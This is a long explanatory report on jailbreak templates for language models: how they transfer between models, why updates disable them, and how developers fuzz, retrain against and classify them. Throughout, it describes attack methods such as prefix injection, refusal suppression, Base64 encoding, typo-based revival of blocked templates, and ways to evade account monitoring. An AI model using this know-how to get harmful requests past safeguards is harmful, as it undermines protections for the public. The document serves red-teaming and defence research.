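The clearest negative result is about AI agents that make payments, not chat models answering harmful questions. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, at test levels where the prompt did not tell the agent to comply. An attack succeeded if it caused a payment the agent had no permission to make.

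| Models beaten | Single-message attacks | Multi-message attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten successful single-message attacks worked on a second model. Overall, an attack that had beaten one model had about a 9 per cent chance of beating another of the remaining 13, so reusing it would usually have failed. That chance is still far above the average success rate of about 0.4 per cent over all attacks and models, though some of the difference may come from a few weak models that many attacks could beat.

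In *APort Vault*, 13 of 853 multi-message attacks beat 13 models on the level where the agent's prompt told it to comply. The paper attributes this to the instruction rather than the quality of the attacks. A transfer experiment should therefore keep the target's standing instructions the same, because changing them can make poor attacks appear to work everywhere.

### From strong models to weak ones

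Transfer in one direction can be much higher than in the other. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured this for prompt injections, instructions hidden in web pages to divert an AI agent from its task. It defined transfer as

transfer from A to B = tasks diverted on both A and B / tasks diverted on A

Injections that succeeded on the most resistant model usually succeeded on less resistant ones too. Those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, one of the less resistant models, worked on other models only 39.1 per cent of the time on average.

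The transfer rate between two models can be higher in one direction than the other even when the attacks are equally good. Suppose 40 templates work on a weak model and only ten, all among those 40, work on a strong one. Transfer from the strong model to the weak one is 10/10, or 100 per cent, while transfer from the weak model to the strong one is 10/40, or 25 per cent. A transfer rate should therefore be reported with the overall attack success rate on the target, so that readers can see how much of the transfer is due to a weak target.

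If the same pattern holds for template fuzzing, the most useful source model is the most resistant one, which was Llama 2 in Yu and colleagues' search. Requiring at least one success on Llama 2 may have removed many templates that worked only on less resistant models, although judge errors would have let some through.

*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found uneven transfer. The researchers took the most successful altered questions for one model and tried them on another. Transfer was strong between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. Questions developed on OpenAI's o4-mini worked better on Qwen2.5-Max than Qwen2.5-Max's questions did on o4-mini. Success fell substantially when questions developed on Qwen2.5-Max were tried on o4-mini, to 40 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. The researchers attribute this to stronger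 safety training at OpenAI. The attack targets the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of a template that gets a model to answer a harmful question.

How models rank from strongest to weakest depends on the attack. In *CASCADE*'s tests, Adaptive broke more questions on Claude Sonnet 4 than on GPT-4o, while the other four attacks that relied on a substitute model broke more on GPT-4o. The best template can also differ between models. Kim and colleagues' two new formats did best on GPT-4.1, but one of the hand-made formats beat them both on Claude Sonnet 4.

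## Why templates transfer and why they stop working

A template that works on one model often works on another. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: weaknesses in refusal training, similarities in how models represent text internally, and training data and outputs that models share. None is well established, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers still don't fully understand why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. A good explanation should also account for why some templates stop working after an update.

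### Weaknesses in refusal training

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization to explain why jailbreaks work, but the two ideas also help explain when templates transfer. Nearly every chat model has competing objectives, so a template that exploits them should work on models from many developers. A template that exploits mismatched generalization relies on a gap in refusal training, so it should transfer only if the second model has the same gap and is capable enough to follow the template.

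To test the first idea, they tried prefix injection and refusal suppression, the two techniques that TurboFuzzLLM later turned into operators, on 32 harmful requests. Prefix injection succeeded on 22 per cent of them with GPT-4, but on only 6 per cent when an ordinary greeting replaced the agreeable opening. Refusal suppression succeeded on 25 per cent, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The first difference, seven requests against two, could be chance, but the second, eight against none, is more convincing.

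For mismatched generalization, they wrote the requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. When the replies were also encoded, this succeeded on 34 per cent of requests with GPT-4 but only 3 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies were mostly too confused to classify. A jailbreak can therefore fail to transfer because the second model isn't capable enough to follow it. *JailMeter* (2026), which retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, likewise found that attacks succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow complex instructions.

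If refusal training has gaps, combining techniques might take a prompt further from the training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its compound attacks on this hypothesis, and Wei and colleagues' figures for Claude v1.3 support it. Prefix injection succeeded on none of the requests, refusal suppression on 16 per cent and Base64 on 38 per cent. Even if the last two had worked on different requests, they would have covered only 54 per cent. The three techniques combined in one prompt succeeded on 66 per cent, so the combination must have worked on some requests where each technique alone failed.

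Four popular role-play templates, which Wei and colleagues took from a website for sharing jailbreaks, are the clearest sign that gaps differ between developers. On GPT-4, the templates succeeded on 75, 53, 50 and 0 per cent of requests. On Claude v1.3, three failed every time and the other succeeded on 9 per cent. Claude even refused a harmless request inside these templates. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Competing objectives alone can't explain the difference, because both models learned to follow instructions and the templates exploit that training in both.

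### Similar internal representations

Angell and colleagues linked transfer to how similarly two models represent ordinary text. To measure this similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each instruction, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest activity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of all these neighbour links in the two models, the similarity is

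similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the researchers used only the two nearest neighbours. For the lemon question, one model's neighbours might be the questions about bananas and bricks, and the other's might be the questions about bananas and the sky. The models share one neighbour out of three different ones, so their similarity on this question is 1/3.

To test whether the correlation between similarity and transfer is causal, Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In three pairs of models from different families, they trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve its refusal training, on 5,120 of its own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5 14B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

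After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. This held for all three student-teacher pairs and for every strength threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. It also held for character strings developed on the students with GCG. The students were never trained on a teacher's response to a harmful request, so they could not have learned the teachers' refusals directly.

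Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not merely a failure of refusal training to generalise. But the two explanations are compatible. Refusal training may link refusals to certain patterns of internal activity, and a template may work by avoiding those patterns. A template that works on one model would then tend to work on another with similar representations, because refusal training would have left the same gap in both.

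The distillation experiment may also be biased, because at each threshold the researchers measured success on the teacher only for jailbreaks that were strong on the student, and training could change which ones those were. Suppose 100 jailbreaks are strong on a student, and 40 of them work on the teacher. Suppose training on extra refusals then makes the student harder to jailbreak, so that only 50 are still strong, and 35 of those work on the teacher. The transfer rate has risen from 40 to 70 per cent, although the teacher hasn't changed and the models may be no more alike. A second student, trained on the same refusals but on a different model's answers, would show how much of the gain came from imitating the teacher. The paper describes no such control.

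### Shared data and borrowed outputs

Models may also share weaknesses because many are trained on overlapping text and some are trained on another model's answers. If this is the main cause, templates should transfer most often between models related in these ways.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide suggestive evidence in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 1,405 jailbreak templates that users had shared online, most of them probably written for ChatGPT, and tested 55 of the templates on six models, using 390 questions on 13 topics. The table compares success with and without a template on the questions about illegal activity, and the last column gives the gain averaged over all the topics.

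| Model | Plain question (%) | With a template (%) | Gain (points) | Gain, all topics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3 | 51.7 | 46.4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 54.4 | 53.1 | 24.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.7 | 52.6 | 45.9 | 17.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 36.6 | 2.7 |
| ChatGLM | 11.3 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 8.4 |
| Dolly | 77.3 | 77.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 |

The templates had the largest effect on OpenAI's two models, followed by Vicuna, a Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna refused most plain questions about illegal activity even though it had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It seems to have learned ChatGPT's refusals along with their weaknesses. The templates had less effect on PaLM 2 and ChatGLM, which came from other developers. This order is consistent with a model's origin affecting transfer, but six models are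 very few. The templates also had little room to improve on Dolly's results, because it answered most questions without one.

*One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same parent and trained simple classifiers on the parent's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would work on its descendants. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the classifiers were right about 75 per cent of the time on a descendant left out of their training. How good that is depends on how many jailbreaks transferred, since always guessing the more common outcome could also score well. A common origin and similar representations explain the result equally well, because a parent and its descendants normally have both.

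Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment doesn't separate these explanations either, because distillation trains one model on another's outputs. They also distilled a larger Llama 3 model into a smaller one, but this hardly changed how similar the two were. They suggest that such models are already about as similar as distillation can make them, because developers often train the smaller ones on the same data or on the larger model's outputs. Shared data could therefore make the models similar, and that similarity could make prompts transfer between them. However, Wu and colleagues' transferred prompts did not work clearly better on models in the source model's family than on models outside it.

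### How to tell the explanations apart

A direct test of gaps in refusal training would start with several copies of one pretrained model. Each copy would get the same instruction-following training but a different set of refusals, for example with or without role play. The copies would most likely still share nearly all of their representations of ordinary text. If role-play templates worked only on the copies that had not learned to refuse role play, the content of refusal training would be the main cause. If they worked equally well on all the copies, the other explanations would gain support.

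To separate the effects of similarity and shared origin, researchers would need to compare related and unrelated pairs of models with the same similarity score. If the related pairs still showed more transfer, shared origin would have to matter in some way that the score doesn't measure. Angell and colleagues' 380 ordered pairs, drawn from three model families, could provide a first comparison.

Testing whether competing objectives cause transfer requires a different experiment, one that compares models with the same refusal behavior but different amounts of instruction-following training. If competing objectives are the cause, templates full of instructions should work better on the models with more of that training.

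### When an update disables a template

Comparing two versions of a commercial model comes close to the first of these experiments, since the versions usually share much of their training. Shen and colleagues tested their templates on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, using 55 from the 11 largest groups of similar templates and 129 from smaller groups. The table gives success rates in per cent.

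| Version | Plain question | Large groups, average | Large groups, best | Small groups, average | Small groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| 13 June | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| 6 November | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The June update made almost no difference, but in November most templates stopped working. The success rate for plain questions stayed the same, so the model had not become more cautious in general. On the November version, questions asked without a template succeeded more often on average than questions asked with one. The model even refused to add one and one inside templates that no longer worked. It seems to have learned to refuse the template whatever the question, much as Claude v1.3 did with role play.

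Templates that had been among the most effective in June had success rates below 10 per cent in November. Similar representations alone can't easily explain this drop, because the two versions of the model probably represented ordinary text in much the same way. A change in refusal training would explain it. But nobody outside OpenAI could measure how similar the versions were, and Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which might have been a separate filter. If it was, the drop would be little evidence about the model itself.

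### What a revived template shows

A template that stops working can often be made to work again. In Yu and colleagues' opening example, a template that had worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on the next version until they added text at the start. In a similar example from Gohil, an old template worked on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which then answered the same question inside a new story. This example compares two different models, and the new story was not a variant of the old template, although Gohil had asked for stories on themes that had worked before.

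In either example, the original weakness may still have been there, and the developer had only taught the model to recognise a particular text. The new text may instead have exploited a different weakness, or the result may be due to chance. When Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the minimum to the maximum. One refusal followed by one success is therefore weak evidence of any change. Gohil set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation, but Angell and colleagues point out that GPT-4's responses can vary even then.

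Suppose an updated colour-refusing model declines the paint-shop template but answers when an opening about a late delivery comes before it. Two controls, each repeated many times, would help to explain why:

- Put the new opening directly before the lemon question, without the paint-shop template. If the model still answers, the opening is a jailbreak in its own right, and the search has found a new weakness.
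- Put an irrelevant opening of the same length before the paint-shop template. If the model answers, the old weakness is still there, and the update mainly taught the model to recognise how the template begins.

If the model declines in both cases, the success depends on the combination, which might count as either. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Gohil reports these controls.

Shen and colleagues came closer to an answer by making small changes to the templates from the large groups and retrying them on the November version of GPT-3.5.

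| Change to the template | Average success (%) | Best template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 47.7 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| Rewording by ChatGPT, first instruction | 37.6 | 68.7 |
| Rewording by ChatGPT, second instruction | 35.9 | 71.4 |
| Typing errors in 1% of words | 26.9 | 51.7 |
| Typing errors in 5% of words | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 27.9 | 85.7 |

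Typing errors in 5 per cent of the words restored half of the effectiveness the templates had lost since June, even though such errors add no new story or argument. Translation and rewording worked nearly as well, which suggests that the errors did not help merely by making the text unfamiliar. For these templates, much of the original weakness evidently remained, and the safeguard depended heavily on exact wording. The model may also have learned to recognise some of the framings themselves, which could explain the other half of the loss.

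The recovery may be somewhat exaggerated. Producing a version that beat the original template's success rate took an average of seven to ten attempts, depending on the method. If the researchers kept the version that did better, some of the gain is due to luck.

### How long templates last

Shen and colleagues tracked the templates that users shared across 14 sources from December 2022 to December 2023 and sorted them into 131 groups by similar wording. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine templates, and these circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger groups lasted 208 days. The earliest large group, built around a well-known persona, spread from January to October 2023 and then stopped, possibly because of OpenAI's updates. But the end of sharing doesn't prove that a template has failed, because users may have found a better one.

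Users also mutate templates by hand. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising and sharing them for more than 100 days. The templates grew longer over the year, with peaks in length in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. The extra length may not have helped much. Among the 55 templates tested on the March version of GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between length and success was only 0.156 and not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suggestion from the operator experiments that longer templates work better.

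*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models how one jailbreak replaces another in popularity, using votes from JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks. In the model, novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, while experienced users favour those gaining votes fastest. A few jailbreaks dominate at a time before others overtake them. The choices are simulated, so the study doesn't show which jailbreaks people used or how well those jailbreaks worked.

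It would be convenient to give templates a half-life, the time in which their success rate falls by half. If success decays steadily from *s₀* to *s₁* over *t* days, the half-life is

t · ln 2 / ln(s₀ / s₁)

For the large groups in Shen and colleagues' test, the fall in success rate from 68.5 to 67.1 per cent between March and June gives a half-life of more than nine years, while the fall to 10.3 per cent between June and November gives one of 54 days, so no single rate of decay describes both periods. A template may work almost as well as before for months and then fail with the next update, so its age alone is a poor guide to whether it still works.

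*JailbreakRadar* (2024) also found that updates affected some attacks much more than others. It repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, most attacks began to succeed less often from 16 February 2024, but the results for GPTFUZZER, PAIR and TAP (a tree-search version of PAIR) remained relatively stable. Results on GPT-4 changed less over time.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared old and new prompts on versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded less often as OpenAI updated the model, but a method that wrote new prompts for each version succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on all three. The updates therefore seem to have blocked known prompts without making the model much more resistant to new ones.

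That may no longer be true. *JailMeter* found that success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a model family. Developers may have made the newer models more broadly resistant, or they may have trained them on attacks that were already public. Testing both old and newly written templates on each new version would help distinguish between these explanations.

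## How developers use the templates

A developer can run a template search to measure how well a model refuses, then train the model to refuse the prompts that worked. Safeguards outside the model can also block a template that gets past refusal training.

### Running a search with PyRIT

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before other people do. In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, an open Python framework for red teaming generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). It includes a version of GPTFUZZER, and PyRIT's documentation page *Prompt Generators* shows how to set up the fuzzer.

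The tester supplies a target model, one or more questions, some seed templates, a rewriting model and a judge. The seeds in Microsoft's example are three jailbreak templates that come with PyRIT. Each of Yu and colleagues' five operators is a separate component, called a converter, and a form of Monte Carlo tree search chooses the seeds. The judge is a chat model that answers a true-or-false question the tester writes. For the colour-refusing model, the question might be whether the response names the colour of a lemon.

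In the documented run, the rewriting model twice returned a template without its placeholder, and the program retried each time. The search then stopped after two queries because the example was set to find only one jailbreak. Microsoft's *GPTFuzzer Prompt Generator* notes that setting a higher number of jailbreaks can help. The judge counted the response as a jailbreak, although it described the response as lacking specifics. A judge that scores specificity, like StrongREJECT's, might have rejected it.

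Microsoft marks the fuzzer as optional and warns that it can be slow. The fuzzer produces prompts that a red team can use in PyRIT's other attacks.

Government red teams also automate their attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. After a model declined a dangerous question, the red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the model eventually gave a detailed answer. The article doesn't explain how the algorithm wrote the prompts, so it may not have been a template fuzzer.

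### Disclosure and release

Before publishing their 2024 paper, Yu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies whose commercial models they tested. They released the program but not the templates it found, which they send only to verified educational email addresses. Goel and colleagues also share their templates only with verified researchers. They consider the added risk minimal because many effective jailbreaks are already public.

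Withholding the templates probably does little to stop attackers, because anyone can run the released program with public seeds for a few dollars. It also makes independent research harder, which may be one reason few later studies test these templates on newer models.

Software researchers usually report a bug privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far this practice can work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that a developer can train a model to refuse one template while reworded versions still work. Another is that the same template may work on several companies' models, so a researcher has to inform all of them.

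### Retraining on successful prompts

Goel and colleagues tested whether the results of a search could make a model harder to jailbreak. They collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Of these, 200 came from the original search on HarmBench questions, and 971 came from trying templates from that search on JailbreakBench questions. They paired each prompt with a safe response that Gemma had written to the same question, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs.

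They then ran a fresh search with 4,000 queries and also retried the old templates. The table gives the percentage of questions broken.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search, HarmBench questions | 100 | 26 |
| All old templates, JailbreakBench questions | 100 | 35 |
| Best five old templates | 98 | 30 |
| Best old template | 75 | 16 |

Successful templates became harder to find and worked on fewer questions. The original search found 30 templates in about 1,380 queries, and together they got the model to answer all 200 questions. The fresh search found 26 in about 3,950 queries, and they got it to answer only 52.

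Both tests reuse questions from the training data. The original templates had succeeded on every question in both benchmarks, so the successful prompts used for training included all 300 questions. The model may have learned to recognise these questions, and the results don't show how it would handle new ones.

The test of the old templates also reuses whole prompts from the training data. Its 30 templates and 100 questions make 3,000 prompts, and 971 of these appeared in training with a safe response. The templates still jailbroke the model on 35 per cent of the questions. The paper doesn't report whether the model continued to comply with some of its training prompts or answered other prompts that it had previously refused.

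To test the colour-refusing model more fairly, developers could train it on questions about lemons and bananas inside the paint-shop and pub-quiz templates, then ask it about bricks inside a new story.

Goel and colleagues don't report whether fine-tuning made the model less helpful. They describe no harmless requests in the training data, so the model may have learned to refuse too much. Developers could check this by putting harmless questions into the same templates. If the colour-refusing model no longer answered a question about how many tins fit on a shelf when the paint-shop story was wrapped around it, the model would have learned to reject the story itself. Something similar seems to have happened to the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which refused to add one and one when the request was inside old templates.

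### Classifiers on prompts and responses

A developer can also use classifiers to check a model's prompts and responses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to protect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers start with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without refusal training writes requests and responses for each category. The researchers then vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model write new attacks, including some templates that further model calls fill in. They therefore train the classifiers on variants much like those a fuzzer produces.

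The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the response while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and it stops the response at the first token *t* for which

p(harmful | r_1, …, r_t) > threshold

If the colour-refusing model starts to write "The label should say yellow", the output classifier should stop it before the customer sees the colour.

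In a template search, the input classifier blocks the prompt before the target can answer, and the output classifier cuts off the response before the withheld content reaches the judge. Either way, the judge should record a failure and the program should discard the variant. The output classifier is probably harder for a fuzzer like GPTFUZZER to get past, because GPTFUZZER's operators change the story around the question, but a successful response must still contain the forbidden content.

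Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on artificial jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that they had kept out of training. The system refused over 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7 per cent.

They had also tested an earlier prototype with human red-teamers. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of questions in an area. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

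The prototype refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, so these two results describe different systems. The human test doesn't show how much protection a developer gets with only 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

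### Checking the prompt and response together

Anthropic's later testing found attacks that its first generation of classifiers missed because they checked prompts and responses separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. The jailbreak tax, or relative loss of accuracy, was 56 and 34 per cent respectively.

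The developers first added an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt. It needed about 50 per cent more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so they added a first check that uses less computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a score from the model's internal activity. NeuronFuzz's alarm score has the same mathematical form, but an attacker uses it to choose which words to change. Customers can't see the activity inside Claude, so they can't use the probe's score this way.

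The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score combines both checks:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with human red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute use is relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the last column is the percentage of production traffic refused.

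| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final version clearly uses less compute than earlier ones. Anthropic puts its total overhead at roughly 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

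The improvement in security is less certain because the final version had only one recorded vulnerability. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, the chance of finding at most one would be

e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

If the final version were no better than the older one, it would still get this result about one time in eight. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed during the research.

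Anthropic says that wrongly refused requests fell by 87 per cent, from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent for the final version. But in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the older pair refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the reduction was only about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final version.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the two-stage system's bounty programme had not found one either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a determined team with good automated search would find.

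### Retraining after a new attack

No classifier blocks every attack, so a developer may also need to respond quickly to new ones. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways to do this from only a few examples. A language model writes many jailbreaks similar to the examples, and the developer fine-tunes a guard (a separate classifier that screens requests) on the enlarged set.

Suppose an attacker's search produces the florist template, and the developer notices two prompts that use it. The developer could use a language model to turn these into hundreds of variants about bakers, tailors and greengrocers. A guard trained on these variants might block the attacker's next prompt as well as the two the developer found.

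This safeguard mainly disrupts the reuse of templates after a search. It can also affect a search in progress, because the selection rule uses past successes to choose which seeds to rewrite. If an update blocks a whole family of templates, those past successes become misleading, and the program may waste queries on seeds that no longer work.

*Rapid Response* found that fine-tuning the guard substantially reduced the success of the observed kinds of attack and of others outside the training distribution, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated variants helped the guard generalise, but they could also increase wrongful refusals if the guard learned from them to block every story about a shop.

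The developer has to notice an attack before responding to it. A template that one person uses a few times may go unnoticed, and even a well-known template can work until the next update.

### Watching for repeated prompts

A search sends many nearly identical prompts from one account, which rarely happens in ordinary conversations. In GPTFUZZER's joint searches, for example, each new template goes to the target with 100 different questions. A monitoring system can measure how similar two prompts are by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both.

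The paint-shop template contains 13 different words. The prompt contains 17 with "What colour is a ripe lemon?" in the gap, and 16 with "What colour is a brick?" The two prompts share 15 of their 18 different words, a similarity of 0.83. Real templates are usually much longer, so the similarity would be closer to 1.

Similarity alone would also flag many legitimate customers. A shop that sorts reviews automatically might send the same instructions thousands of times, with a different review each time. A useful system would need other signs too, such as an unusually high number of refusals.

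Even then, most flagged accounts could be innocent. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 accounts are running searches. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. Suspending every flagged account would block all requests from the innocent customers too. A human review or a temporary limit would do less harm.

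Monitoring disrupts a search mainly by limiting how many queries an attacker can send. GPTFUZZER's results on GPT-4o showed that a smaller query budget can make a large difference, and the classifier tests suggest the same. Red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found in Anthropic's older system. Few customers could send that many suspicious prompts if the developer closed accounts early.

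An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, or search on an open model and send only the best templates to the commercial one. The second approach is less reliable because templates transfer poorly to some newer models. There are few public figures on how often account monitoring catches template searches or how many customers it wrongly blocks.

### Why old templates are a weak test

The simplest way to test a defence is to send it a fixed list of known templates. Suppose the developer of the colour-refusing model trains it to refuse the exact text of the paint shop, memoir and pub quiz templates. Those three now have a success rate of zero, as they would against a much more robust model, even though the florist template works as well as before.

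Many templates that had stopped working on GPT-3.5 worked again with small typing errors in them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted old persona templates but not some newer ones.

Classifiers have the same problem. Anthropic's first-generation pair blocked over 95 per cent of attacks it had not seen in training, but people who could adapt to its behaviour found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, and the attack success rate was about 1.4 per cent. The red-teamers had not been trying to defeat the probe, so the test did not measure how easily someone could learn to avoid it.

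In Goel and colleagues' retraining experiment, the old templates scored 35 per cent and the fresh search scored 26. But trying all 30 old templates meant 30 prompts per question, while the search averaged only 20, many of them variants that didn't work. The two tests also used different questions. A longer search might have beaten the old templates.

Developers can rerun old templates after each update to check whether an earlier weakness has returned. Software developers do the same with inputs that once crashed a program, which they call regression testing. Finding new weaknesses requires a new search of the complete system, with its classifiers switched on and a stated limit on the number of queries.

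### Results from 2026

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found and the cost of finding one.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
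|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Random combinations of public techniques broke two of the four models, and expert guidance made success far more likely. The test recorded no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used only basic, publicly documented techniques, so a search that adapts to either model might still succeed.

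Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's card from November 2026, lists jailbreak robustness and real-time safeguards separately in its contents. A template may get past the model but fail against the complete product, so comparing success rates means little unless developers state which safeguards were active.

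AISI measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though the comparison covers only certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

Protection varies widely within the same period. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvements to investment in safeguards, which would also explain why the most dangerous subjects have the best protection.

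AISI's red team had still jailbroken every leading model it tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Three months later, The Star reported that the red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The team's success shows that the strongest safeguards can still fail against a determined search. An ordinary customer might not be able to do the same, because the team has more skill and time than most attackers.
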